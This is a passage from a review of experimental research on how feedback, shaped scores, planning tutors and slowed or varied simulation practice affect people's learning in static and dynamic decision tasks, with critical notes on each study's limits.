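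In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994), 323 students did the same baseball task. The researchers again varied the parts of the feedback. They also varied its format (numbers and text, or graphs) and whether it was standard or more elaborate. Task information was again necessary for improvement, while format and elaboration made little difference. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it shows which parts people needed but not how much they gained overall.

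The evidence from many studies together is somewhat less clear. Karelaia and Hogarth compared accuracy in the first and last blocks of trials, which were on average about 100 trials apart:

| Feedback | Accuracy at the start | Average gain in accuracy | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Outcomes | 0.44 | 0.15 | 99 |
| Own use of cues | 0.34 | 0.21 | 25 |
| Task information | 0.23 | 0.29 | 33 |

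The groups in the table are hard to compare because they came from different studies with different tasks, and people who start out more accurate have less room to improve. These differences may explain why outcome feedback looks worse than no feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore ran regressions that controlled for the starting level and for features of the task. Task information was the only kind of feedback with a significant effect, adding about 0.1 to the product of matching and consistency, the part of accuracy that depends on the person. In the regressions on accuracy itself, even task information had no significant effect, possibly because accuracy also depends on chance and on how predictable the task is, which makes a modest effect harder to detect. The controlled experiments are therefore stronger evidence for task information than this comparison across studies.

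### A use for information about one's own judgments

In *To thy own self be true*, Youmans and Stone (2005) looked for conditions in which people benefit from learning how they make their own judgments. Participants estimated the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a large American survey, then received feedback and made the same judgments again. Information about their own judgments did little by itself, as in the baseball experiments, but combining it with task information improved accuracy more than any other feedback, including task information alone.

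A plausible explanation is that people need a standard to compare themselves with. Learning that the interview accounts for half of your decision isn't much help unless you know that it should account for a tenth. But this doesn't explain why the same combination gave no extra benefit in the baseball experiment. The two experiments used different tasks, and Youmans and Stone also broke errors down in more detail.

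Youmans and Stone found that task information helped participants mainly by making their judgments less spread out and more consistent. The lens model equation can't detect the change in spread because it relies on correlations, which ignore how widely judgments are spread. Suppose three people's incomes are $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and someone guesses $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet two of the guesses are off by $20,000. Less spread makes sense when the cues predict weakly, because the best guesses then stay fairly close to the average. The results also mean that, in practice, we can't neatly attribute better matching to task information and better consistency to information about one's own judgments.

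*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of research on feedback in general, found that feedback tends to work less well as it moves people's attention from the task to themselves. Feedback about someone's own judgments risks causing this shift. This may be one reason to present it together with task information, although the meta-analysis did not test this combination specifically.

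### When people already know the task

Task information can help only if people don't already have it, and sometimes the wording of a problem supplies it. Most people asked to predict college grades would guess that school grades matter more than height, but they couldn't make such a guess about cues called A, B and C.

Adelman (1981), in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, varied how well the relationships suggested by a task's content matched the real ones. When the content gave no hints, people reached higher accuracy with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. Perfectly predictable outcomes contain no noise, so noise can't be the only reason outcome feedback was less effective. People also have trouble working out from a series of single results how much each of several cues contributed.

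Adelman's result also suggests that people may gain less from task information when experience has already taught them the right weights. But experience can also teach people to use the wrong cues. Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, describes research by Gaeth and Shanteau in which experienced soil judges let moisture influence their assessment of a soil's texture, although it is irrelevant. Training reduced this influence and improved their accuracy. In Durbin's own experiment, which used a task with irrelevant information, people who got cognitive feedback had better accuracy, matching and consistency than people who didn't.

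Cognitive feedback can also help professionals. In *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*, Krotow (1992) randomly assigned naval intelligence analysts to cognitive or outcome feedback. The setting was fictitious, but the task resembled one that analysts routinely do in the fleet. The analysts who received cognitive feedback made more accurate decisions, which suggests that it gave them something their professional experience had not.

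However, experts who follow feedback about cue weights too literally might lose some of their advantage. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. This suggests that experts noticed useful things that the formulas left out, or combined the cues in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. Feedback that lists the weights of a few measured cues doesn't include any of this.

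### From single judgments to simulated software projects

In nearly all of the experiments so far, the judgments were static. Predicting one baseball team's wins doesn't change how many games the next team will win. But in the shop, this week's order changes the stock the manager will have in four weeks.

This makes it harder to calculate task information from past records. The manager who counts goods on order has exactly 100 units in stock every week from week 5 onwards, so nothing correlates with stock in those weeks. An analyst who used only these records would conclude that goods on order have no relationship with later stock, even though the manager keeps stock steady by paying attention to them. Because good control can hide relationships that people need to know about, researchers tend to describe causes, delays and decision rules in dynamic tasks instead of listing correlations.

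In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid tested whether cognitive feedback also works in this kind of task. People managed a series of simulated software development projects, where managers face delays much like the shop manager's. If a manager hires programmers because a project is behind schedule, they may take weeks to become useful, and experienced staff lose time training them. The project can therefore fall further behind just after the manager makes a sensible decision.

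In one experiment, three groups managed a project with different kinds of feedback. One group received only outcome feedback, and another received feedforward in a training session before the task. The third received cognitive feedback, which helped them see how the parts of the project were related while they managed it. According to *Exploration of Outcome Feedback*, the information added to outcomes concerned decision rules and the structure of the task. The cognitive feedback group performed best, followed by the feedforward group, while the group with only outcome feedback performed poorly.

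Outcome feedback ranked last, which fits the evidence on delay, because each result in a software project reflects many earlier decisions. The outcome-only group is also the natural baseline. People doing a dynamic task nearly always see some results of their actions, so this group in effect received no help.

The reason cognitive feedback beat feedforward is less certain. People trained beforehand have to remember the advice and recognise when it applies. Cognitive feedback arrives during the task, when a manager can use it immediately on a particular problem. It can also correct a misunderstanding that has already shown up in the manager's decisions. But the two groups received different information, and at different times, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same explanation would have worked just as well before the task, or whether feedforward would have been as effective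 if people could have consulted it as they worked.

*Feedback in dynamic decision making* (Goodwin, 1991), a master's thesis supervised by Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, made the same three-way comparison with a simulator of software projects. Cognitive feedback again outperformed both alternatives. This only weakly supports the earlier result, because both studies came from the same group at the Naval Postgraduate School and may overlap.

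### When the feedback stops

Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid's ranking applies to performance while people have the feedback. Langley (1995), in *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, tested whether people in a dynamic task keep their gains after they stop receiving the feedback.

Langley had 64 management students play independent oil producers in a model developed with planners at Shell. In each of 25 simulated years, they decided how much new capacity to build to maximize profit. Every student did this six times over two weeks, under different patterns of demand and different strategies by other producers. A control group saw only their results. During the first three runs, but not the last three, a second group could also click through a diagram of causes and effects, a third could consult a recommended decision rule, and a fourth could do both.

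In the first three runs, all three groups with extra help earned more than the control group. After the help was removed, their performance levelled off or declined slightly, while the control group kept improving. By the sixth run, there was little difference between the groups. Students who had used the decision rule did best at the start and then declined. Those who had used the diagram stayed at roughly the same level, as one would expect if they had understood something about the market instead of copying a recommendation.

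This last difference may not be real, because each group had only about 16 students. For example, the share of the diagram group that beat Langley's benchmark fell from 56% in the fourth run to 35% in the sixth, a drop from about nine students to about six. The statistical tests also seem to treat all 384 runs as independent, although each student contributed six, so they probably make the early advantage look more certain than it was.

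The students also made little use of the help. Those with the extra screens spent an average of 7.2 minutes on them in the first run and only 1.4 minutes by the third. Participants in Größler's study also made little use of the help pages. Langley's result is therefore weak evidence about what people would retain if they studied the feedback properly, but better evidence about what happens when consulting it is optional.

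Langley concluded that the feedback sped up learning without producing a lasting improvement. The control group caught up, but some needed as many as six runs of 25 simulated years, which is more experience than a real oil executive can get. Faster learning is a modest benefit for people who can practise many times, because they will eventually learn the same things from experience. It matters much more for people who face a decision once every few years.

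The lens model experiments give even less information about retention. Balzer and colleagues' students waited a week between their two sets of baseball predictions, but they received the feedback after the wait, just before the second set. Youmans and Stone's participants also repeated their judgments after receiving feedback, but they were not tested again later to see whether the improvement lasted. The most encouraging result is from a follow-up that Durbin describes, in which the soil judges still benefited from their training a year later.

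The soil judges had an easier lesson to retain than the oil producers, though. They had to stop using one cue, moisture, which would still be irrelevant the following year because the task was static. The oil producers had to balance prices, demand and capacity that would arrive years later, and those conditions changed from one run to the next. People who rate a series of finished work, including the work of AI agents, may be in a position similar to the soil judges', provided that the same cues keep predicting good results.

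## Immediate signals that stand in for late outcomes

Besides giving feedback on past decisions, designers can show people useful information each time they choose, long before the real outcome arrives. They might display the current state of the system, or give each action a score that includes its later effects.

### Showing the state of the system

Psychologists often study this with a game in which the option that pays more now lowers everything the player earns later. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, had students choose between two buttons 250 times. Apart from a little random noise, the pay depended on h, the number of times a student had picked the long-term option in the last ten choices:

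- long-term option: 10 + 7h points
- short-term option: 30 + 7h points

The short-term option always gives 20 more points immediately. But a long-term choice raises h for the next ten choices, adding 7 points to each. Those 70 points make it worth 50 more than a short-term choice overall. A student who always picks the long-term option soon earns 80 points per choice, compared with 30 for one who always picks the short-term option. The students knew none of this, and the screen did not show h.

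Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, found that people resisted the short-term option better in this kind of game when the screen had cues that matched the game's hidden state. Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, describe the display as a row of ten lights showing the current state. The cues helped more when they let people apply what they had learned in one state to the next. For example, a player can notice that pay rises as the lit one moves to the right if the lights are in order, but has to learn the meaning of each light separately if they are scattered.

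For the shop manager, a similar cue would be the stock plus the goods on order. After each week's order, this total should be 160, made up of 100 units in stock and four weeks of orders at 15. The manager who ignores goods on order raises this total to 170 in week 3, but the stock doesn't rise above 100 until week 7. If the screen showed the total, the manager could notice the mistake four weeks sooner.

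A cue that only partly reveals the state may not help. Zaval and Gureckis gave 180 students a screen with zero, two, five or ten lights and had them make 500 choices. The game had ten states, so only the screen with ten lights distinguished all of them. Students with ten lights picked the long-term option more often than those with two or five, but their advantage over students with no lights was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Earlier experiments, including one in *Navigating through abstract decision spaces* (Otto, Gureckis and colleagues, 2009), had found such an advantage.

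The five lights formed a circle, and the lit position went round it twice as the state rose from lowest to highest. The same light could therefore mean low pay at one time and high pay at another. Only the students with this display failed to choose the long-term option significantly more than half the time. *Learning in noise* (Gureckis and Love, 2009) found that noise in the cues also strongly impaired people's ability to find the best strategy.

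### Scores that include future value

Even with a perfect cue, people still have to work out what each state is worth. A *shaped reward* does this for them. Designers give every state s a value Φ(s), which estimates how good it is to be in that state. When an action moves a person from state s to state s′, they add a bonus or penalty to its immediate reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to a reward that comes one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full and F is simply the change in value. Suppose a person can choose between two actions:

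| | Pays now | Change in the value of the state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | −8 | −3 |
| Action B | 2 | +3 | 5 |

Someone who looks only at the immediate pay will choose A, and someone who looks only at the score will choose B.

In Otto and Love's game, the value of a state could be the number of points that past long-term choices will still add. Each turn, the player receives 7h of these points, which lowers the value by 7h, and a long-term choice raises it by 70. If we ignore the end of the game, adding the change in value to the points received gives the long-term option a score of (10 + 7h) − 7h + 70 = 80 and the short-term option a score of (30 + 7h) − 7h = 30. The long-term option now always scores 50 points higher, which is its true long-run advantage, instead of 20 points lower.

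The formula comes from machine learning, where researchers proved that bonuses of this form never change which strategy is best in the long run. The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. Over a series of actions, the bonuses add and subtract the value of each intermediate state once, so only the values of the first and last states remain, and someone who returns to the starting state gains no bonus overall. If designers reward progress but don't subtract the same amount when people go back, they may reward people for moving back and forth.

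Psychologists and computer scientists tested such scores in four experiments. In the first, 186 people routed an aeroplane between six cities, and the screen showed the profit or loss of each flight. Finding the best route required planning four steps ahead and accepting losses along the way. For some players, the researchers replaced the profits on the screen with scores, but they always measured performance by the real profits. The median player lost 18.75 points a round without scores and gained 5 with scores based on the exact value of being in each city.

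Scores based on rough values, which depended only on the distance to the most profitable city, helped less but still significantly. A simpler bonus of 50 points for every flight towards that city, with no penalty for flying away from it, did not significantly help. This bonus made a bad shortcut look better than the best route, so even a player who planned perfectly with these numbers would have chosen the wrong route.

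The second experiment, with 316 people, showed that a score also has to be easy to use. Players who saw the complete score as a number of stars gained a median of $0.17 a round, compared with a median loss of $0.73 for players without stars. Others saw only the bonus as stars and had to add it to the profit themselves. They did not do significantly better than players without stars, although the instructions told them to pick the flight with the highest sum. Like the people who gave up on Bois's rule card, they may not have wanted to keep doing the arithmetic.

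The other two experiments used real work. In one, 111 people had ten days to finish five writing tasks and earned a $20 bonus only if they finished them all. Some saw points computed to show how much closer each task would bring them to the bonus. Of these, 85% finished all five, compared with 56% of those who saw no points or the same number of points for every task. The points mainly got people to start, since nearly everyone who completed the first task completed the rest.

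In the last experiment, people also had a second set of five tasks, which took about as long but paid only $1. With the computed points, which were negative for these tasks, 11% of people worked on them, compared with 33% without points and 42% with points based on the length of each task. But the computed points did not significantly increase the share who finished the $20 project, so the clearest benefit was less wasted effort.

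These results show that computed scores work well as a tool, but they provide little evidence about learning, because people had the scores throughout. A preliminary follow-up suggested that players did no worse on the same task after the scores were removed, but the researchers did not test whether any benefit carried over to other tasks. The writing experiments were also partly about motivation. People knew about the $20 from the beginning, and the points may have made unpleasant work feel more rewarding without teaching them anything new about its consequences.

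### Feedback on how people plan

Several of the same researchers later tried to teach people a decision strategy that would still be useful without the scores. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), people moved a spider through a web in three steps. Each location hid a gain or loss, which people could pay $1 to reveal before they moved. The amounts were at most 4 in the first step, 8 in the second and 48 in the third. The best strategy was therefore to look at the final locations first and stop looking as soon as a gain of 48 turned up.

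An automated tutor calculated the value of each possible click from its cost and how much it was likely to improve the final choice. If someone clicked on a less useful location, the tutor made them wait and highlighted the locations they should have clicked on. This gave people feedback on their planning before they had chosen a path. A second group got feedback only on their moves, such as being told that they should have gone left, and a third group practised without feedback. Everyone then took a test without feedback, scored on a scale where 0 is the result of picking paths at random and 100 is roughly the best possible.

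| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step task, immediately | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step task, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with its own participants, so the higher score after a day doesn't mean people improved overnight. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues made the amounts equally large in all three steps, so the simple rule of looking at the end first no longer worked. Feedback on planning still helped, with a score of 77.2 compared with 59.0 for practice alone.

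The feedback on moves was also immediate and correct, but it did not help in the first three tests. The hidden amounts changed every time, so learning that going left was better in one web did not help in the next. Looking at the end first was useful in every web. People who had received feedback on planning did this in 98% of test rounds, compared with 66% for people who had practised without feedback. This difference statistically accounted for the whole gain in scores.

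Callaway and colleagues' results are much better evidence of lasting learning than Langley's experiment with oil producers, because the gain persisted without the feedback, on a harder task and after a day's wait. But a day is a short delay, and the five-step task rewarded the same strategy as the training.

The road trip resembled the training task less obviously. People looked up hotel prices for a trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so it again made sense to look at the end first. People who had received feedback on their planning did significantly better than those who had practised without feedback, but not significantly better than those who had received feedback on their moves. Although almost all of the planning-feedback group had learned to start from the end during training, they checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of trips.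 Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, because doing both tasks in one session made it easier to guess that they were related.

In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. They had apparently learned the strategy without learning much about when it was useful. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors for real decisions.

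Callaway and colleagues also tested the tutor's two parts separately. Neither the waiting time nor the information about better clicks significantly improved scores on its own, but together they raised the average from 75.8 to 87.5, possibly because people can easily ignore a correction when the mistake has no penalty.

### When more information makes decisions worse

How a screen presents information can affect performance and learning differently. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers had people control an inventory using either graphs or tables. People with graphs performed better, but those with tables showed stronger evidence of learning. The graphs may have made the task easier from the start and left less to learn, or people using tables may have had to think harder about the numbers. A company that chose its display based on early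 performance could pick the one people learn less from.

Adding true information can make decisions worse. Otto and Love divided 78 students into three groups. After each choice, one group saw only the points they had earned. A second group also saw how many points the other button would have paid, known as the *forgone reward*. The third group saw false forgone rewards, which made the long-term option appear to pay 5 points more immediately when it actually paid 20 less.

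| Information about the other button | Long-term choices | Share of the maximum possible points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% |
| True | 21% | 51% |
| False | 90% | 93% |

After every long-term choice, students given true information saw that they could have earned 20 points more. In that group, 19% tried the long-term option once and never chose it again, while nobody in the other two groups did. The false information put just as many extra numbers on the screen, so confusion from those numbers can't explain the harm. Otto and Love also estimated how much weight each student gave to the forgone rewards. Students who gave them more weight made fewer long-term choices when the information was true and more when it was false.

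The true information compared what the buttons paid at that moment, but the students needed to know what the choices were worth over the next ten turns. Designers could fix this honestly by showing the shaped scores of 80 and 30, which would also favour the long-term option, and explaining how those scores include later pay. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* similarly suggests that people may overcome their attraction to the worse option if cues show them a clear immediate outcome for the better one.

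Feedback can also do harm outside games like this. The 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, which found that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self, also found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. A typical person with feedback therefore did better than about two-thirds of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, which is a strong reason to test each new signal before relying on it, even if it seems obviously useful.

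It is less clear how often people should see results. *Reward and Feedback in the Control over Dynamic Events* (Osman, Glass and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Lurie and Swaminathan in which people made stocking decisions for a shop and saw the results after every period, every third period or every sixth. Those who saw results after every period changed their decisions more often and did worse. Lurie and Swaminathan suspected that frequent results drew people's attention to minor changes and made them forget what they had learned over a longer time.

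Osman and colleagues found the opposite in three experiments. People adjusted three inputs to keep a changing output close to a target, and saw the output either every time or only every fifth time. Overall, they performed worse when they saw it less often, even though after each decision everyone received a reward that roughly indicated how well they were doing. In the first experiment, for example, some people gained 10 points when the output was closer to the target and 5 when it was further away. This coarse signal evidently could not replace the exact output.

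A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. If sales vary randomly from one period to the next, a single result is weak evidence of whether the last decision was good, and someone who waits for several results is less likely to react to luck. When people control a changing system, they also need the latest result to know the system's current state before making their next decision. If this explanation is right, it would make sense to show people the current state often but summarise the success of past decisions over longer periods, though neither experiment tested that combination.

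### What a stand-in signal has to get right

An immediate signal helps people learn the best choices only if it ranks the action with the better late outcome above the one with the worse. It doesn't have to predict those outcomes exactly. Otto and Love's true information and the bonus for flying towards the most profitable city were both related to profit, but they ranked worse actions above better ones and led people away from the best choices.

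Someone also has to know the system well enough to compute the signal. Suppose a designer adds shaped scores to the button game but thinks a long-term choice raises the points earned per turn for two turns, when it actually does so for ten. The designer will then add 14 points for a long-term choice instead of 70. This doesn't make up for the 20 points lost immediately, so the long-term option scores 6 points less than the short-term one, and anyone who follows the scores will choose wrongly every time.

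This can happen despite the mathematical proof about shaped rewards, which applies only to someone who adds up the scores over the whole game. That person will still find the best strategy, whatever values the designer has used. But people need the scores because they don't look that far ahead, and someone who looks only one step ahead depends on the designer having got the values about right.

In the flight game, the researchers could calculate exact values because they had written the rules. Even for the writing tasks, they first had to ask other workers how unpleasant each task was. An organisation would have to estimate the values from old records or expert opinion, and the records can mislead in the same way as correlations from a well-run shop. The right values can also change, just as the figure in the shop's ordering rule has to change when deliveries slow down.

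Such signals are therefore least available for new kinds of decisions with poorly understood consequences, where people would need them most. Simulated outcomes that people might see before rating an AI system's work have the same limit, since a simulation is only as good as its account of what happens next. When people already understand a decision well, an organisation could often let a computer make it, so the reason to teach people is that they may have to decide without the computer. Callaway and colleagues' approach suggests a compromise in which people practise in a simulation with known rules and then apply the strategy to similar real decisions. This depends on people recognising which real decisions are similar, and in the road trip experiment most of the benefit was lost at that step.

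## Slower and more varied practice in simulations

The designer of a simulation decides how fast time passes in it. Compressing time brings results sooner, so a delivery that takes four weeks in a real shop might arrive after four minutes. Slowing time gives people longer to think about each decision, which can matter even if results already come quickly. A simulation can do both. For example, it can skip the weeks of waiting for a delivery but pause for as long as a shop manager needs to choose an order.

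### What compressed time changes

If each week in the shop lasted a minute, the manager would see week 10's surplus after ten minutes and could start again the same afternoon. Compressing time this way shortens the wait but doesn't make it easier to tell which order caused which result.

In *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, Gonzalez argues that these games can speed up learning and let people experience events that are rare in real life, such as disasters. The evidence is mixed. Two studies, one by Fu and Gonzalez and the other by Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, found that people learned to play the beer game. In Paich and Sterman's simulated market, however, practice did not overcome the difficulty of complex feedback.

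People can also keep making obvious mistakes as they practice. Gonzalez and Brunstein describe a simulation called MEDIC, in which 12 students diagnosed and treated 56 patients. After each patient, the students learned whether their diagnosis was right and whether the treatment had worked. Their results improved, but they kept testing for a symptom that couldn't help them with the diagnosis, and did so in 32% of patients. That symptom, one of four, was equally common in all four diseases, and the students had a table that showed this. Each test also took time and damaged the patient's health.

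These experiments had no comparison group that practised at natural speed, which would have taken years for the beer game. They therefore show whether people learn in compressed time, but not how much the compression contributes to their learning.

### Learning from remembered cases

The argument for slowing practice down comes from *instance-based learning theory*, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere presented in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making* (2003). According to the theory, people in dynamic tasks learn mainly by collecting individual cases, not general rules. Each case, or *instance*, consists of a situation, a decision and an outcome. For the shop manager, the process would work like this:

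1. The manager sees the current situation, such as 85 units in stock and sales of 15 a week, and recalls similar ones.
2. The manager considers a possible order and blends the outcomes of similar past orders into one expected value. If nothing similar comes to mind, the manager uses a rule of thumb.
3. The manager either considers another order or stops and places the one with the highest expected value.
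4. When the result arrives, the manager uses it to correct the value stored with that decision.

Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, give a simplified mathematical version. Each memory i has an activation Aᵢ, which measures how easily it comes to mind:

Aᵢ = ln Σ(t − t′)^(−d) + noise

The sum covers every past occasion t′ on which the person met that instance, and d is the rate of forgetting. Recent and frequent experiences therefore have higher activation. The probability of recalling a memory, and the expected value V of an option, are:

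pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the outcome stored in memory i, and τ determines how strongly the more active memories dominate. Suppose the manager has placed the same order twice in this situation, earning $10 four steps ago and $40 one step ago. With d = 0.5, τ = 1 and no noise, the older memory has a weight of 4^(−0.5) = 0.5 and the newer one has a weight of 1. The manager recalls them with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, so the expected value is $30. In the full theory, memories of less similar situations also have less weight.

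The fourth step is difficult when outcomes are late, because the manager has to decide which memories to correct. The original theory had no formula for this, and most of the tasks used to test it gave immediate feedback. Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods in a game where people moved through a grid to find the most valuable of four targets. People played 40 rounds on the same grid, with at most 31 moves per round. One version of the model gave every move in a round the full value of the target reached at the end. Another gave earlier moves less credit. With a discount of 10% per step, a move ten steps before the end got 35% of the value. A third estimated the value of each position from the next position, much as shaped rewards do, except that the model had to learn the values itself.

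The model that gave equal credit to every move matched people's performance best. The model that learned the value of each position did worse than people at first but eventually overtook them. If people also credit every order equally in the shop, a surplus in week 10 will make all the recent orders look bad, including the sensible ones. Giving more credit to later orders would be no better, because the latest ones haven't arrived yet.

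This part of the theory is still unsettled. In *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, Gonzalez (2023) reports that models that learned the value of each position behaved much like people in other tasks. Gonzalez also names recognition and feedback as the theory's least developed parts. So the theory explains more about how people use similar past cases than about how they learn from late outcomes.

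It does predict that people who practise with more time per decision will have more instances in memory to draw on when they later have to work fast. The extra time lets them consider more options, each of which adds an instance, and take in the results. People who always practise fast consider few options and have less to recall.

### Four slow runs against twelve fast ones

Gonzalez tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2004. Thirty-three students ran a simulated water plant, a network of tanks joined by pipes. They had to pump the water through the network before a series of deadlines, with no more than five pumps running at once. Water arrived on a schedule they didn't know, and each pump needed cleaning after they switched it on or off. The task was originally a simplified model of mail sorting at the United States Postal Service, with pumps in place of sorting machines.

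The fast group did six 8-minute runs on each of three days. The slow group did two 24-minute runs on each of the first two days, with the same events happening at a third of the speed, and then six 8-minute runs on the third day. Both groups practised for 48 minutes a day, but before the third day the slow group had completed four runs and the fast group 12. The slow group did better on the third day, although it had never worked at the faster speed before.

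In a later experiment with the same task, students made about 44 decisions per run. At that rate, the slow group would have had about 33 seconds per decision during practice and the fast group about 11, but the fast group would have made about three times as many decisions in total.

An earlier paper, *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload* (Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere, 1999), appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of people and the same schedule. The two groups performed about equally well on the first day, and then the slow group improved faster (p = 0.002). Nearly all of the benefit of slower practice went to students with below-average scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns.

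Lerch and colleagues also checked whether players were learning cases or rules. They compared each decision with standard scheduling rules, such as giving priority to the tank with the least time to spare for the water it holds. As players improved, they followed these rules less closely, and the decline was steeper in the slow group. Low scorers in the fast group, who learned least, followed the rules more closely over time. These results fit the idea that good players remember what worked in particular situations, but the players may also have found a better rule that the researchers didn't test.

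Another limitation is that the same events happened in every run. The slow group may have had more time to notice when and where water would arrive, which would not help them on a new schedule. The experiment therefore shows that slow practice prepares people for a faster version of the same situation, but it doesn't show whether slow practice prepares them for an unfamiliar one.

### Free time or free attention

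In Gonzalez's *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, 51 students practised the water task for two days in three groups. One group had the slow schedule described above, and another had the fast one. The third had the slow schedule but also had to watch warning lights and gauges and respond to radio calls. On the third day, everyone did six fast runs of the water task without the extra tasks.

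Only the students who had practised slowly without other tasks improved significantly between practice and test. They improved more than the fast group (p = 0.02) and the group with extra tasks (p = 0.03), while those two groups did not differ. The type of practice accounted for 17% of the variation in improvement that the rest of the analysis left unexplained in the first comparison (partial eta squared = 0.17) and 13% in the second (partial eta squared = 0.13).

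The group with extra tasks had as many runs as the slow group, and the runs were just as long, but it didn't get the benefit. So longer runs are not enough, and people also need their attention free to use the time. Gonzalez's later chapter on decision-making games describes the third-day test as having a high workload, which would suggest that calm practice prepares people for juggling several tasks. The original experiment can't show this, because participants no longer had the extra tasks on the third day.

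The improvement was also modest in practical terms. Across all groups, students delivered an average of 84% of the water on time during practice and 88% on the third day. A program that chose pumps at random but never left one idle delivered 83%. The "low" scorers on the Raven test, who again gained most from slow practice, were low only relative to this group, in which nobody scored below 45 out of 60.

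There seems to be no independent replication of either experiment. Both come from the same laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and use the same task. The slow and fast groups in the workload experiment had 33 members in total, the same number as in the 2004 experiment, so the two experiments may share participants, although the workload paper calls the earlier study "different but related". If they do, the second result would add little support for slow practice over fast practice.

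Both experiments also test time pressure much more directly than delay. A counter in the water task shows how much water has missed each deadline, so players see the results of their decisions within minutes. The fast group lacked time to think. The shop manager has a whole week for each order, so a second week would probably not help. Sterman's players in the investment game did badly even without a time limit.

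Slow practice is therefore most promising for people whose real work is hurried, such as emergency staff. Simulations that compress years into minutes bring results sooner, but they also add the kind of time pressure that hurt learning in the water task if the clock keeps running while people think. Letting people pause the simulation before each decision would avoid this.

### Practising on different kinds of cases

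If people learn from remembered cases, practising on varied cases should help them cope with something new, because they are more likely to remember something similar. Gonzalez and Madhavan tested this with simulated airport screening in *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*. Students looked at X-ray images of luggage for up to four seconds each and clicked on any dangerous object. Half of the bags contained one.

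On the first day, one group searched 400 bags for objects from five categories: guns, knives, scissors, glass objects and metal tools. A second group searched for objects from only one of these categories, and a third had no training. The next day, all three groups searched 100 bags for dangerous objects that belonged to none of the categories, without being told what to look for.

| Training | Objects found in training | New objects found the next day | False alarms the next day |
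|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% |
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% |
| None | – | 30% | 20% |

An instructor who judged the training by first-day results would have chosen to train people on a single category, which was nearly useless for finding new objects. The one-category group also clicked on more harmless objects, so its members had trouble telling what was dangerous and weren't just looking for the category they had trained on, such as knives.

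The study had only 12 people per group, and the paper's uncorrected proof contains inconsistent statistics. For example, the overall test for the second day implies 60 participants instead of 36. The reported significance levels are therefore doubtful, although the difference between 69% and 35% is large.

Brunstein and Gonzalez (2010), in *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training*, found a similar benefit with 72 students and tested whether more objects help. Students practised with either five or 20 objects, which were all knives, all tools, or a mixture of knives, guns, scissors and sharp glass. A day later, everyone searched for five new tools. The scores below measure how well people could tell targets from harmless objects, where 0 means not at all.

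| Objects in training | 5 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Tools | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Mixture | 1.98 | 0.83 |

Students who practised with the mixture did best, but in every row, those who practised with 20 objects did worse than those who practised with five. The number of bags was the same, so each of the 20 objects appeared only about a quarter as often. People apparently need several kinds of examples and enough practice with each.

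The scores for tools are surprising, because if only similarity to remembered cases mattered, people who had practised on tools should have been the best at finding new tools. Brunstein and Gonzalez point out that tools were harder to learn, but this applies mainly to students who practised with 20 of them. Among students with five objects, all three groups did almost equally well during training, and those with tools still did worst the next day. Variety may help people form a general idea of what a threat looks like, a process that the simple version of instance-based learning doesn't include.

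Varied practice does not always help. Brunstein and Gonzalez cite earlier research in which searching for common tools helped people find rare ones, but searching for unrelated objects did not. Gonzalez and Madhavan cite experiments in which skills transferred only when the test required the same mental procedures as the training.

Luggage screening is also a static task, since one bag doesn't affect the next. For the shop manager, varied practice would mean different patterns of demand and delivery times. Langley's oil producers faced different conditions in each run, but the control group did too, so that experiment can't show whether the variety helped.

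### What an overnight gap can show

Both the water and the luggage experiments tested people the day after their last practice session. Gains that last overnight don't depend on having just practised, but they may still disappear within a month. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list the length of the gap after practice as one of seven factors that affect how well people retain a skill, and mention work in which this gap can be long, such as military operations, extended space flight and the start-up of industrial plants.

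Fast practice might even have the advantage if the test came longer after practice. In the activation formula, every repetition strengthens a memory, and the fast group in the water task went through the same events 12 times, compared with four for the slow group. The slow group's larger collection of cases might make up for this, but finding out would require a later test.

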